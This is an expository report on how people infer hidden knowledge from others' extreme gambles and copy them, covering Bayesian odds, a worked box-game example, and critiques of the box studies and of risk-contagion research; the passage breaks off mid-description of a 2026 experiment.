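# How people infer hidden knowledge from others' risky choices and follow them

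## What a risky choice can tell an observer

People learn much of what they know by watching what other people choose. Economists call this social learning. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as updating beliefs after observing what others do, observing how it turns out for them, or talking with them. In this report, the agent is the person or machine whose choice is observed, and the observer is the person who watches and then chooses. Hidden knowledge is information about the outcome that the agent has and the observer lacks. One form of social learning begins when an agent bets heavily on an outcome that seems very unlikely. The observer can conclude that the agent is reckless or mistaken, but can also suspect that the agent has hidden knowledge that makes the bet much safer than it appears, and may then decide to make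 the same bet.

*You must know something I don't*, a psychology paper on this inference, opens with an everyday example. A guest at a party overhears someone in a hushed voice urging a friend to buy a large block of shares at once, in a company whose share price is at a record low with no sign of recovery. Based on public information, this is terrible advice, yet the guest may well conclude that the speaker has inside information and that the price is about to soar. Overhearing the remark matters because if the speaker had pitched the shares directly to the guest, the guest would have had to wonder whether the speaker was trying to unload them.

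### Rival explanations of the same gamble

Hidden knowledge explains the advice by changing the odds as the speaker sees them. In *Risky Behavior Implies Privileged Information*, a poster on the same research, Richardson and Jara-Ettinger (2019) point out that the same action can be high-risk for an ignorant agent and low-risk for a knowledgeable one. If the speaker has seen an unannounced takeover offer, buying the shares is hardly a gamble, and someone with an ordinary attitude to risk could recommend it.

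Someone who takes a gamble that looks bad may have a high risk tolerance rather than hidden knowledge that the odds are better than they look. Risk tolerance is how much expected gain a person will give up, or demand, to take a gamble whose odds they know. *Emulating Agricultural Disease Management* reports the results of a common test in which 50 visitors to a pork-industry fair and 50 online workers each made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. It classed 16% of the visitors and 22% of the online workers as risk tolerant because they picked the safer lottery fewer than four times. A person can meet that threshold by accepting only a somewhat lower average payoff for a chance at a bigger prize. Presumably a much smaller share of people have a taste for extreme risks, which are gambles that someone without hidden knowledge would almost never accept over the safe option.

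The speaker may also have made an error, such as confusing two companies, misreading a chart, or not thinking about the choice at all. (If the agent is a machine, it may have malfunctioned.) Errors are common even in simple tasks. *Real or bogus*, a study of who falls for phishing emails, gave people a list of paired lotteries whose odds changed from row to row. Someone with steady preferences should switch from one column to the other once, but only 66.5% of participants did. The rest may have misunderstood the task or not cared much which lottery they got. Earlier tests found far less inconsistency among students, 13% in one American sample, so the likely rate of error depends heavily on who is choosing.

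An observer might also think that the person taking the risk wants the prize more than most people would. Even infants seem to reason this way. *Dangerous Ground* reports that children of 12 to 15 months infer how much an agent values a goal from the danger it accepts to reach it. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by fixing the prizes in advance, which leaves knowledge, risk tolerance and error as possible explanations. Context helps a lot in choosing among them. *You must know something I don’t* acknowledges that few of us credit reckless teenagers or gambling addicts with inside information, however outlandish their bets.

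### Bayes' rule for a risky choice

Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh these explanations against each other. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write $K$ for "the agent has hidden knowledge" and $R$ for "the agent takes the risk". Then

$$\frac{P(K \mid R)}{P(\text{not } K \mid R)} = \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(R \mid K)}{P(R \mid \text{not } K)}$$

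The fraction after the equals sign is the prior odds, which describe how likely the observer thought hidden knowledge was before seeing the choice. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the choice is if the agent has hidden knowledge than if it does not. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, on the left, which describe how likely the observer should think hidden knowledge is after seeing the choice. Doctors use the same formula to read test results. In an example from *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, a positive result multiplies the odds that the patient has the disease by its likelihood ratio, 10.3, whatever those odds were before the test.

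Risk tolerance and error both enter the denominator of the likelihood ratio, since either can lead an agent without knowledge to take the gamble. The observer can use the rule without telling them apart, because the denominator is the overall rate at which agents without knowledge take this gamble.

### A worked example

Suppose that the safe option pays 3 tokens for certain. The risky option is a pick among $n$ closed boxes, one of which holds 4 tokens while the rest are empty. The observer sees which box the agent picked and can pick the same one. (This is the game that Richardson and Jara-Ettinger used in their experiments, with between 2 and 80 boxes.)

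For anyone choosing blind, the gamble is a bad one at every size. A blind pick is worth $4/n$ tokens on average, which is 2 tokens with two boxes and 0.05 with eighty. Someone who knows where the 4 tokens are should of course take them. Now let $q$ be the observer's probability that the agent knows the right box. With probability $q$, copying wins 4 tokens. Otherwise the agent was guessing, and the copied box is as good or bad as any other. A risk-neutral observer, meaning one who cares only about the average payoff, should copy if

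$$4q + (1-q)\frac{4}{n} \ge 3, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q \ge \frac{3n-4}{4n-4}$$

The threshold is 0.5 with two boxes, 0.72 with ten and about 0.75 with eighty, and it never exceeds 0.75. It rises because a wrong inference does more harm when there are more boxes, since copying a guesser wins half the time with two boxes but almost never with eighty.

So a more extreme risk is stronger evidence of knowledge, because fewer ignorant agents would take it, but the observer also needs more confidence before copying it. Expressed as odds, the threshold for copying is $3 - 4/n$, which rises from 1 at two boxes to 2.95 at eighty. If informed agents always gamble, the 80-box gamble justifies copying on a weaker prior than the 2-box gamble does, provided that ignorant agents take it less than about a third as often as they take the 2-box gamble. That seems likely to hold for people, but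 it is an empirical question.

Suppose informed agents always take the 80-box gamble and uninformed agents take it 8% of the time. The 8% is based roughly on *You must know something I don't*, in which 91.8% of participants' bets were safe when they had to choose before seeing anyone else's choice. That figure pools gambles of every size from 2 boxes to 80, so it is only a rough guide to the 80-box gamble. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.08, or 12.5. An observer who initially thought hidden knowledge was as likely as not has prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds are 12.5 and $q$ is 12.5/13.5, or about 0.93. This is well above the threshold, and copying is worth about 3.7 tokens on average, against 3 for playing safe.

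An observer who sees the same gamble but began with a prior of 5% should not copy it. The likelihood ratio of 12.5 turns prior odds of 1 to 19 into posterior odds of 12.5 to 19, so $q$ is about 0.40. Hidden knowledge now seems about eight times as likely as before, but copying would still earn only 1.6 tokens on average. At this likelihood ratio, copying is the better choice only if the prior is at least about 19%.

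Recklessness can weaken the case for copying as much as a low prior does. If the observer again has an even prior, but 30% of uninformed agents are reckless and always gamble while the other 70% still gamble 8% of the time, an uninformed agent takes the risk with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.08, or 0.356. The likelihood ratio drops from 12.5 to 2.8, and $q$ falls to about 0.74, just below the threshold. Copying is then worth 2.96 tokens, slightly less than not copying.

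*Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) analyses a more general version of this problem. It shows that copying is worthwhile if the likelihood ratio of what the observer saw is at least the odds at which the risk becomes worth taking, divided by the prior odds. (The paper's odds concern whether the risky action is profitable, rather than whether a particular agent is informed, but the same arithmetic applies.) For the 80-box gamble, this threshold is 2.95 with an even prior and about 56 with a prior of 5%. The sceptical observer should therefore copy only if ignorant agents take this gamble less than about once in 56 times.

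Some agents in Antić and Pei's model face low costs and take the risky action whatever they know, much like the reckless gamblers in the box game. An observer who sees a single risky choice cannot tell whether one of them or an informed agent made it. If half of all agents are informed, their formula gives that choice a likelihood ratio of 10.5 when 5% of agents have low costs, and about 2.2 when 30% do.

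Watching the agent gamble again helps a lot to rule out error but rather little to rule out recklessness. If an informed agent is informed about every gamble, and uninformed agents gamble only through independent slips, each further 80-box gamble multiplies the odds that the agent is informed by another 12.5. Two in a row raise $q$ to 0.89 even for the observer with the 5% prior. But a reckless agent gambles every time, so if 30% of uninformed agents are reckless, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3, however many gambles the observer sees. That caps $q$ at 0.77 for the observer with the even prior, barely enough to copy, and at 0.15 for the observer with the 5% prior. A single safe choice is much more informative. It shows that the agent is uninformed, because informed agents in this example never make one.

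The example makes some simplifying assumptions. Few people are risk-neutral, and a cautious observer needs a higher $q$. For instance, if the value of tokens to the observer grows with the square root of their number, the 80-box threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.86, which the observer with the even prior still exceeds in the version without reckless agents. Knowledge can also come in degrees, and an agent might have only a strong hunch about one box. A risk-neutral agent should act on a hunch only when at least 75% sure of it, since a 75% chance of 4 tokens is worth 3 on average, the same as the safe option. Copying a sensible agent whose hunches are well founded should therefore at worst break even on average.

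It is also unrealistic to give the observer these numbers, because real observers have to guess how often ignorant people gamble, and their guesses differ. In *People's perception of others' risk preferences*, participants predicted how other people would choose between a guaranteed payout and various lotteries, and they varied considerably in how they saw others' preferences relative to their own. Two observers with the same prior can therefore see the same gamble and disagree about what it means. Observers may also have to guess what the agent wants. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* argues that a learner who is deciding whom to copy must know or infer what those people want. Everyone in the box game wants tokens, but someone who buys a collapsing share might want a vote at the company's next meeting, which is no use to a party guest hoping for a quick profit.

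### Inferring, copying and copying wisely

The evidence often doesn't separate three questions: whether the observer infers hidden knowledge, whether the observer copies the choice, and whether copying is wise. The observer with the 5% prior infers a good deal from the gamble and is right not to copy it. An experimenter who recorded only choices would wrongly conclude that the gamble had not changed the observer's beliefs.

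The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make, because people can copy a risk without inferring anything. Ciranka and van den Bos (2019), in *Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making*, describe several ways peers can push a young person towards a gamble, regardless of what the peers know. Taking the risk may earn approval. Their presence may also make the possible rewards feel larger, or distract the young person and make choices more erratic. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that behaviour can converge without learning, for instance when people benefit from doing what others are doing.

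Whether copying is wise depends on facts that the observer may have badly wrong, above all how many of the agents who take such risks are informed. An observer can be quite sure that the agent knows something, copy, and lose. Observers can also copy too little, which is the mistake that participants in controlled experiments consistently make, according to Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026) in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*. Copying can help even when the agent has no hidden knowledge. In the main experiment of *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), every participant could see all the information that anyone had, and people still benefited from being able to imitate one another.

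Choices are harder to interpret when many people choose in turn. A herd is a run of people making the same choice after seeing one another choose. An information cascade is a herd in which people ignore their own information because earlier choices outweigh it. In an example from *Agenda Setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes*, Alice's own evidence favours one burger restaurant, but she has seen Bob and Carol choose another. If she assumes that their choices reflect evidence as good as hers, she has two pieces of evidence against one, and she sensibly follows them. The next customer then sees three people at the second restaurant, although Alice's presence adds no evidence to Bob's and Carol's. A passer-by can't distinguish Alice from someone who preferred that restaurant all along. This is why Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*,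 elicited participants' beliefs as well as their choices.

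## The view that an extreme risk signals hidden knowledge

People readily accept that others like things they don't, such as durian. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger argue that people are much less accepting of differences over risk. If someone treats something as safe when we think it dangerous, we feel an urge to correct them. But the worse the gamble looks, the harder it is to believe that they have overlooked the danger. In *You must know something I don't*, the full manuscript of their study, Richardson and Jara-Ettinger conclude that observers therefore explain an extreme risk by hidden knowledge rather than by ignorance or a love of risk.

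Observers will infer hidden knowledge from an extreme risk only if they believe that risk tolerance varies much less from person to person than tastes do. *People's perception of others' risk preferences* offers partial support for this condition. Its 172 participants compared a guaranteed $100 with various lotteries, first for themselves and then as they thought an average other player would. 47% expected others to be more risk-seeking than themselves, 39% expected them to be about the same and 14% expected them to be more risk-averse. The gaps were not large. On a scale where 1 means that the sure $100 is a lot better and 3 means that the two options are equally good, participants rated a 10% chance of $1,000, which is worth $100 on average, at 1.67 for themselves and 2.05 for others. But an observer can believe both that the average person dislikes risk and that one person in ten will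 bet on anything. How much an extreme gamble reveals depends on beliefs about those exceptional people, and the study measured only beliefs about the average player.

People can also take a dangerous act as a sign that the agent knows less than they do. *Dangerous Ground* gives the example of seeing a child run along a cliff and recognising that the child is unaware of the danger. The box game largely rules out ignorance as an explanation, because the agent and the observer can both count the boxes. But the party guest can't be as sure that the speaker has looked at the share price.

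### Working backwards from choices to knowledge

The argument extends existing models of how people infer what others think and want. In these models, the observer assumes that agents maximise utility, meaning reward minus cost, and works backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that would make it the best available. If someone walks past a nearby coffee shop to reach another a few blocks away, the observer infers that the walker thinks the two shops differ in quality. Earlier research mostly looked at costs that the agent knows in advance, such as the extra walk. The new proposal is that people reason the same way about risk, but assume a much narrower range for what others might find acceptable.

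*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a typical recent version of such a model. Its agents do not always take the best action, but they take an action more often the cheaper they expect it to make reaching their goal. The observer knows this and uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal and beliefs together. As an illustration, the same kind of rule in the box game would make an agent's chance of gambling

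$$P(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V - 3)}}$$

where $V$ is the number of tokens the agent expects to win by gambling, 3 is the safe payment, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. An informed agent expects 4 tokens and an ignorant one expects $4/n$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives these figures:

| Boxes | Ignorant agent gambles | Informed agent gambles | Likelihood ratio |
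|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 7% | 73% | 10.6 |
| 80 | 5% | 73% | 14.7 |

The likelihood ratio rises with the number of boxes, as the argument requires, but most of the rise has occurred by ten boxes because an ignorant gambler can never give up more than the 3 safe tokens. If people reason this way, they should see an 80-box gamble as only somewhat stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than a 10-box one.

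In *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, Jern and Kemp (2011) tested whether people infer knowledge from choices in roughly this way. An influence diagram is a graph of a decision whose arrows show what the decision-maker knows and what affects the payoff. On this account, inferring what someone knows means inferring which arrows lead into their choice.

In the experiment, a machine displayed two different shapes out of a possible three. A card covered both shapes, only the first, or neither. A player then picked a shape and earned 10 points for each of the machine's shapes that it did not match. Fifteen students saw a record of another player's ten rounds, which showed all the shapes but not the card. After each round, they judged which card the player had been using.

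A player who can see both shapes always avoids both. A player who can see only the second avoids that one but has an even chance of matching the first. A player who sees neither avoids both a third of the time. With equal priors, Bayes' rule therefore gives a 55% chance that a player who avoids both shapes in one round can see both, and an 86% chance after three such rounds. If players never make mistakes, a single match means the player cannot see both shapes.

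The students' judgements followed this model closely, with a correlation of 0.95. A purely logical model, which uses only rounds that strictly rule out a card, reached 0.45, because the students grew more confident with each perfect round even though a blind player could have been lucky. A model in which players choose each shape in proportion to its expected payoff reached 0.61. The students evidently expected other players to play well but allowed for error. In one record, a single late round showed that the player could see neither shape, and several students wrote that this round might have been a mistake.

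Jern and Kemp's second experiment shows why risky choices are hard to interpret. The card now went on after the player had chosen, and it determined which shapes counted for points, so participants had to infer what the player valued. The model made exactly the same predictions as before, because a player who can't see a shape behaves like one who doesn't care about it, and it again did well (a correlation of 0.92). So an observer can't tell from a choice alone whether the agent has unusual knowledge or unusual tastes. In these games, participants knew from the rules which of the two could vary. Someone who watches a stranger take a terrible gamble has to decide between them, and Richardson and Jara-Ettinger claim that people infer unusual knowledge.

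Jern and Kemp (2015), in *A decision network account of reasoning about other people's choices*, extended the approach with three experiments on inferring goals and knowledge, and again found that it did better than the alternatives. Later, Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni, in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, asked whether people find an explanation of behaviour more satisfying when it is simple, meaning that it cites few reasons, and when it has rational support, meaning that it makes the behaviour a probable choice for a rational person. Participants seemed to care about both qualities when the explanations differed in what the person liked, but only about rational support when they differed in what the person knew.

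Inside information rates very highly on rational support, since an informed agent is very likely to take the gamble. But rational support corresponds only to $P(R \mid K)$ in Bayes' rule. It leaves out how rare inside information is and how often people without it would gamble. If people judge how likely an explanation is the way they judge how satisfying it is, they will infer hidden knowledge too often. These experiments measured satisfaction, so they don't show that people make this mistake.

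Recent evidence also suggests that people are more likely to infer a hidden justification when an act seems more out of place. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read about people who shared food by, for example, biting from the same burrito. Participants were more likely to infer that utensils were far away if the two people had a formal relationship, in which sharing a burrito is more uncomfortable. They inferred a hidden circumstance rather than hidden knowledge, but the reasoning is very similar.

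### Copying people who seem to have found something

Observers in the shape game could see how each choice turned out, but those in *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) could not. Participants steered avatars around an online field and earned rewards while inside a hidden, slowly drifting circle. Each participant saw everyone's movements but only their own score. Players have a reason to keep moving until they find the circle and then to slow down or stop, so an observer who understands this can infer that a player who has stopped is probably being rewarded.

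The first experiment had 682 participants in groups of one to six. In the second half of the game, players on their own scored 0.17 on average, while players in groups of six scored 0.23. Hawkins and colleagues compared these scores with those of simulated groups. Simulated players who drifted towards the middle of the group, or copied others at random, stayed below 0.20 in groups of up to six. Only those who copied players that seemed to have found the reward matched the human gains. Slow movement was a good sign that a player had found it, since real players moved about half as fast inside the circle as outside it.

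A second experiment placed 28 participants among four computer-controlled players to study individual choices. Participants steered towards stopped players rather than moving ones, but only when the participants themselves were earning nothing (p = 0.02 for the interaction). This pattern did not appear in rounds where the other players were invisible, although the sample was too small to show reliably that the two kinds of round differed.

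The third experiment, with 454 participants, changed the controls so that players could not stop, and the sign of success became spinning on the spot. Larger groups again did better, but the advantage seemed weaker when the rewards were noisy. Players in the noisy version settled for lower scores, so spinning was weaker evidence of a good location, and the players whom others copied were in slightly worse places (d = 0.08). Similarly, a gamble is less informative when many ignorant agents take it.

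These experiments show that people can infer unseen success from behaviour and copy selectively. They do not involve risk, because a player who stops gives up very little. Participants also saw their own score as soon as they reached a location, so they could have learned by trial and error that following stationary players improved their score. The box studies avoid this problem by giving participants no feedback.

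### The first box study

Study 1 had 120 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 40 in each of three groups. A server error removed one, and ten other recruits failed the comprehension checks and did not take part. Each participant played 14 trials of the box game from the worked example. Participants read that the agent was a person from an earlier experiment who either knew what was in each box or was just betting. The agent gambled every time. Participants knew their winnings would add up to a bonus, but did not see the outcome of any bet.

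Over the trials, the number of boxes grew from 2 to 80 in the rising-risk group and shrank from 80 to 2 in the falling-risk group. Before choosing, both groups saw which box the agent had picked. The control group had the rising order but chose before seeing the agent's pick, so they could not copy it. The manuscript gives the ratio of expected values as between 2 to 1 and 20 to 1 in favour of the safe bet, but the ratios calculated from the box counts range from 1.5 to 1 (3 tokens against 2) to 60 to 1 (3 against 0.05).

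| Group | Safe bets | Same box as the agent | Another risky box | Mean knowledge rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising risk | 62.0% | 34.4% | 3.6% | 5.87 |
| Falling risk | 61.3% | 31.4% | 7.3% | 5.38 |
| Control | 91.8% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 6.02 |

Seeing the agent's choice clearly made people gamble more. The reported test of the difference (χ² = 191.54, p < 0.001) appears to treat every bet as independent, although each participant made 14, but the effect is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. Participants placed 91% of their risky bets on the agent's box in the rising-risk group and 81% in the falling-risk group. If the agent had merely made them keener to take risks, they should have spread their bets over the boxes and chosen the agent's box at most half the time.

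Almost half of the control group's few gambles landed on the agent's box by luck, which would be very unlikely if most had come on trials with dozens of boxes. People without knowledge therefore probably take the 80-box gamble much less than 8% of the time, the pooled rate used in the worked example, so the gamble is stronger evidence of knowledge than it was in the example.

The last column shows how likely participants thought it was, when asked after the final trial, that the agent knew what was in the boxes. Their ratings were significantly above the midpoint of 5 overall and did not differ between groups. The control group's ratings support the inference view because these participants had always placed their bets before seeing the agent's, so they had no copying of their own to justify.

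But the ratings are low for people who had just watched someone take 14 bad gambles in a row. If a rating of 1 means 0% and a rating of 9 means 100%, the group averages are between 55% and 63%. An observer who starts with an even prior and thinks informed agents always gamble would reach those averages only by believing that roughly 60% to 80% of uninformed agents gamble every time. That belief is hard to reconcile with the claim that people doubt anyone has such a taste for risk. The conversion is rough, since people don't treat rating scales as probabilities and an average can hide a split between the convinced and the unconvinced. Even so, the manuscript's conclusion that people reject the idea that the agent simply prefers risk seems too strong.

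The falling-risk group saw the 80-box gamble first, so they were expected to suspect the agent of having knowledge earlier than the others did. The results did not support this prediction. Participants who gave a rating of 5 or more reported when their suspicion began, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.73).

### Reading the over-betting index

The main evidence that the size of the risk matters is how copying changed over the 14 trials. The over-betting index for a trial is the share of participants who copied the agent minus the share who would have picked the agent's box by chance if everyone had gambled, which is $1/n$ with $n$ boxes. In the rising-risk group, the index rose almost without interruption (its rank correlation with trial number was 0.947, where 1 is a perfectly consistent rise). In the falling-risk group, it showed no clear trend (0.176, p = 0.547). The two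 correlations differed significantly (p = 0.003). On the manuscript's reading, the rising-risk group became convinced as the gambles got worse, while the falling-risk group was convinced from the start.

But the chance rate changes with the number of boxes, so the index can move when behaviour does not. Suppose that 33% of participants copy the agent on every trial, whatever the risk. This is arithmetic on the paper's definition, not data:

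| Boxes | Share who copy | Chance rate subtracted | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | −17 points |
| 10 | 33% | 10% | +23 points |
| 80 | 33% | 1% | +32 points |

The index climbs from −17 to +32 in the rising order, giving a correlation of 1, and drops from +32 to −17 in the falling order, giving a correlation of −1. The reported 0.947 is therefore not evidence that people copied more as the risk grew.

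The 0.176 is more informative, because the number would have been strongly negative if people had copied at a steady rate. The index could stay roughly level in the falling order only if more people copied as the number of boxes went down. This counts against the manuscript's interpretation that participants who saw the worst gambles first copied from the start and did not become more likely to copy later.

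Both correlations fit a simpler pattern in which copying grows from trial to trial regardless of the risk. For example, take 14 made-up box counts with the same end points as the study's: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80. Suppose 12% of participants copy on the first trial and the figure grows by 3 percentage points a trial in both orders. The correlation is then 1 in the rising order and about 0.15 in the falling order. Average copying is 31.5% in both, close to what the study found. The reported correlations therefore cannot rule out this pattern, although the example does not show that participants behaved this way.

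Copying that grows over time could still come from inference, since each further gamble is more evidence that the agent knows something. People would then be persuaded by the repetition rather than by the size of any one gamble. *You must know something I don’t* acknowledges a similar possibility, that an agent who always takes the risky bet may look like one of the knowledgeable people mentioned in the instructions.

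One point in favour of the manuscript's reading is that copying an 80-box gamble requires more confidence than copying a 2-box one, as the worked example showed. If participants weighed their chances and copied as often at 80 boxes as at 2, many of them must have become more confident as the risk grew, or have been very confident all along.

A better correction for luck would use the people who bet on other boxes. If participants who ignore the agent pick at random, their lucky hits equal their misses divided by $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of boxes. With misses at 3.6% of bets, that is 3.6 percentage points at two boxes and about 0.05 at eighty. The raw copying rate therefore needs almost no correction, and plotting it trial by trial would show directly whether people copied extreme risks more than mild ones.

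### The second box study

Study 2 repeated the rising-risk condition with 80 new participants, but this time the agent switched to the safe bet on trial 7 for half of the participants and on trial 11 for the other half. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger wanted to know whether participants were using the agent's knowledge or had merely come to feel that taking risks was all right.

Before the switch, participants copied 26.7% of the agent's bets in the early-switch group and 36.8% in the late-switch group. Afterwards they almost always played safe, on 95.3% and 96.3% of trials respectively. Among the 50 participants who took any risk, the median last gamble came on trial 6 in the early-switch group and trial 10 in the late-switch group, the last trials on which each group could copy a gamble.

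*You must know something I don't* treats this result as confirmation that participants took the switch as a sign of ignorance. But someone who copied the agent without considering what it knew would have done the same, because the agent was now choosing the safe bet. The result is still evidence against a lasting increase in participants' own appetite for risk, one form of the risk contagion discussed in the next section.

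The manuscript also reports a correlation of 0.939 between the index before the switch and the index on the same trials of Study 1. This correlation adds little, because both indices subtract the same chance rates in the same order and would rise together even if copying were flat in both studies.

The knowledge ratings are better evidence that participants were making inferences about the agent. They averaged 2.82 in the early-switch group and 3.6 in the late-switch group, both well below the midpoint, compared with 5.4 to 6.0 in Study 1. Participants evidently revised their beliefs about the agent, which someone copying blindly would have no need to do. However, this comparison is between two separate studies, and participants in Study 2 gave no rating before the switch.

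The ratings, though, are mainly evidence that people infer ignorance from a safe choice. That inference is easier than inferring knowledge from a risky choice, because an informed agent would not have chosen the safe option, but a reckless agent might take a risk without knowing anything. The Study 1 ratings, which test the harder inference from an extreme risk to knowledge, were only slightly above the midpoint.

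Participants also said whether they wished they had taken the risky bet less often. The late-switch group was expected to have more regrets, since they had copied an apparently ignorant agent for longer. The two groups gave nearly identical answers (4.11 and 4.04 on a nine-point scale), and both leaned towards being happy with their bets. The manuscript does not establish why, but one possible reason is that nobody ever saw a bet lose. Participants may also have felt that copying was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

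### Whether the instructions planted the idea

Participants in both studies knew from the start that the agent might know what was in the boxes. This makes the inference much easier for them than for the party guest, who has to think of inside information unprompted. Participants may also have copied because the instructions hinted that copying was a good idea.

According to the manuscript, the hint probably encouraged the inference but cannot explain the results. Its reasoning is that if participants had merely assumed from the instructions that the agent was knowledgeable, the rising-risk and falling-risk groups would not have differed in how the index correlated with trial number.

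This reply fails because, given the problem with the index, a difference between the two correlations cannot show that the size of the risk, rather than the instructions, led people to copy. Participants who acted on the hint in the instructions and copied at a steady rate would have produced correlations of 1 and −1, the largest difference possible. The actual results don't fit perfectly steady copying, but they do fit participants who acted on the hint and copied more as the trials went on.

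This objection is weaker against the Study 2 ratings. Participants dropped the idea that the agent was knowledgeable when it began playing safe, which they should not have done if they had simply accepted a hint. They must have been checking the agent's choices against the two possibilities they had been given. The ratings don't show whether participants would have thought of those possibilities themselves, but according to the manuscript, studies of spontaneous inference were under way.

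It cites one related experiment in which participants seem to have had no such hint. In a communication game that Rubio-Fernández reported in 2017, some objects were supposedly visible only to the listener. When the speaker said "blue fish" although "fish" would have been enough, 76% of listeners reported suspecting that the speaker could see a hidden orange fish. So an odd choice of words can make people suspect hidden knowledge even when under the rules of the game there should be none. But the speaker risked nothing, and listeners did not have to bet money on their suspicion.

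### Publication and later work

The full account of both box studies is a manuscript on an author's website, formatted as an anonymous conference submission. Richardson and Jara-Ettinger published only an abstract in the conference proceedings, and it leaves out the failed predictions and the limitations. Neither study seems to have a published replication.

*Who Peeked?*, a later paper relevant to parts of the argument, found that children use proportions and ordering to judge whether someone knew which gumballs they were selecting. The children were explaining improbable successes, so they had already seen the bet succeed, unlike the participants in the box studies. *Who Peeked?* also cautions that children may have been able to do its task without thinking about knowledge.

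Wages (2021) argues in *A Normative Lay Theory of Risk-taking* that observers generally find risk-taking ambiguous and need to know more about the risk before they can interpret the behaviour or the person. This fits poorly with the idea that an extreme risk points to hidden knowledge by default. It fits the box studies better, since their participants knew the prizes, the number of boxes and the two possible kinds of agent, and still rated the agent's knowledge only a little above the midpoint.

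## The view that risk-taking spreads without any belief about knowledge

Someone who watches a friend gamble may gamble more afterwards without wondering what the friend knows. This could happen in two main ways. The observer's own risk tolerance might shift towards that of the people observed, which is called risk contagion. Alternatively, the friend's choice might make that one option more attractive without changing the observer's general attitude to risk.

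The cleanest tests use gambles whose odds everyone can see. If a pie chart shows a 50% chance of winning, an agent who takes the gamble knows no more about the odds than the observer. If observers still move towards the agent's choices, a suspicion of hidden knowledge is probably not the reason.

### A change of taste or a bonus for the chosen option

Both explanations build on a standard formula for how much a person values a gamble, the power utility model:

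$$U = p \cdot r^{\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of winning, $r$ is the prize and $\alpha$ measures risk tolerance. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 1 is risk-neutral. A lower $\alpha$ makes large prizes less appealing and favours safe options, while a higher one favours gambles. For example, someone choosing between a sure 20 and a chance of winning 40 should gamble only if the chance is at least $0.5^{\alpha}$, which is 50% for an $\alpha$ of 1, 62% for an $\alpha$ of 0.68 and 27% for an $\alpha$ of 1.87.

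In this model, risk contagion is a change in $\alpha$. *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences* (Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) combined such modelling with brain scans and found that people's risk preferences shifted after they watched and learned from another agent's choices. The shift acted through how the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, represented the riskiness of a gamble. The brain's representation of expected value did not change. This fits contagion better than inference, because an observer who suspected that the agent knew something would revise the odds, and therefore the expected value.

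Suzuki and colleagues also found activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when participants updated their beliefs about the other agent's preferences. Participants were more susceptible to contagion when this region's activity was more strongly coupled with the caudate's. So they were thinking about the agent's preferences rather than the agent's knowledge.

Chung, Christopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Social signals of safety and risk confer utility*, proposed the other explanation, in which an option gains value because someone else chose it. Ciranka and van den Bos express the idea by adding a single term to the formula:

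$$U = p \cdot r^{\alpha} + \psi$$

where $\psi$ is the bonus that a peer's choice gives to the option chosen. According to Technology Networks, a science news site, the brain data pointed to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, as the place where social information enters a personal choice. Gutoreva and Ludvig (2024), in *Risky Decisions from Personal and Observed Experience*, summarise another of Chung and colleagues' findings: the same risky choice by others can be a gentle nudge to an observer who likes risk and a strong push to one who doesn't.

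A new $\alpha$ should affect even gambles that the observer has never seen anyone take, and it could persist after the other person has left, whereas a bonus should affect only the option that someone chose. The preregistered study *Learning from Observing Others* (2025) offers some evidence of persistence. Its participants made choices alone, then watched either a risk-seeking or a risk-avoiding person, then made choices alone again. In the last block, those who had watched the risk-seeker made significantly riskier choices than those who had watched the risk-avoider.

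A third model did better than either in an experiment by Seon, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*. Their 43 participants learned to predict the gambling choices of a cautious partner and a risk-seeking one. They then made their own choices, believing on some trials that one of the partners would later see what they had chosen. Participants gambled less when the cautious partner would be watching (p = 0.028) and somewhat more when the risk-seeking one would be (p = 0.072). The best-fitting model left their tastes unchanged and mixed in a simulation of what the partner would do:

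$$P(\text{gamble}) = (1-\omega)\,P_{\text{own}} + \omega\,P_{\text{partner}}$$

where $\omega$ is the weight that a participant gives to the partner's likely choice. However, these participants were expecting an audience, and they did not see the partner choose on the gambles in front of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the other two models fail when people simply watch someone gamble.

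### Gambles with nothing to hide

Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful recent test of contagion in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*. They adapted Suzuki and colleagues' task and told participants that the people they would observe had no extra knowledge of the task. A pie chart showed the odds of each gamble, and nobody saw how any gamble turned out.

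The first experiment had 40 participants, recruited through Peking University. Each made 30 choices alone between a sure amount and a gamble. In the next session they alternated between choosing for themselves, watching another person choose and predicting that person's choices for money. They then repeated both sessions with a different person to watch. Both of the people they watched were computer simulations that the experimenters presented as real. One was cautious and gambled about 25% of the time ($\alpha$ = 0.68), while the other was risk-seeking and gambled about 75% of the time ($\alpha$ = 1.87). In the replication, Pan and colleagues used the recorded choices of real participants and excluded anyone who said they did not believe the set-up.

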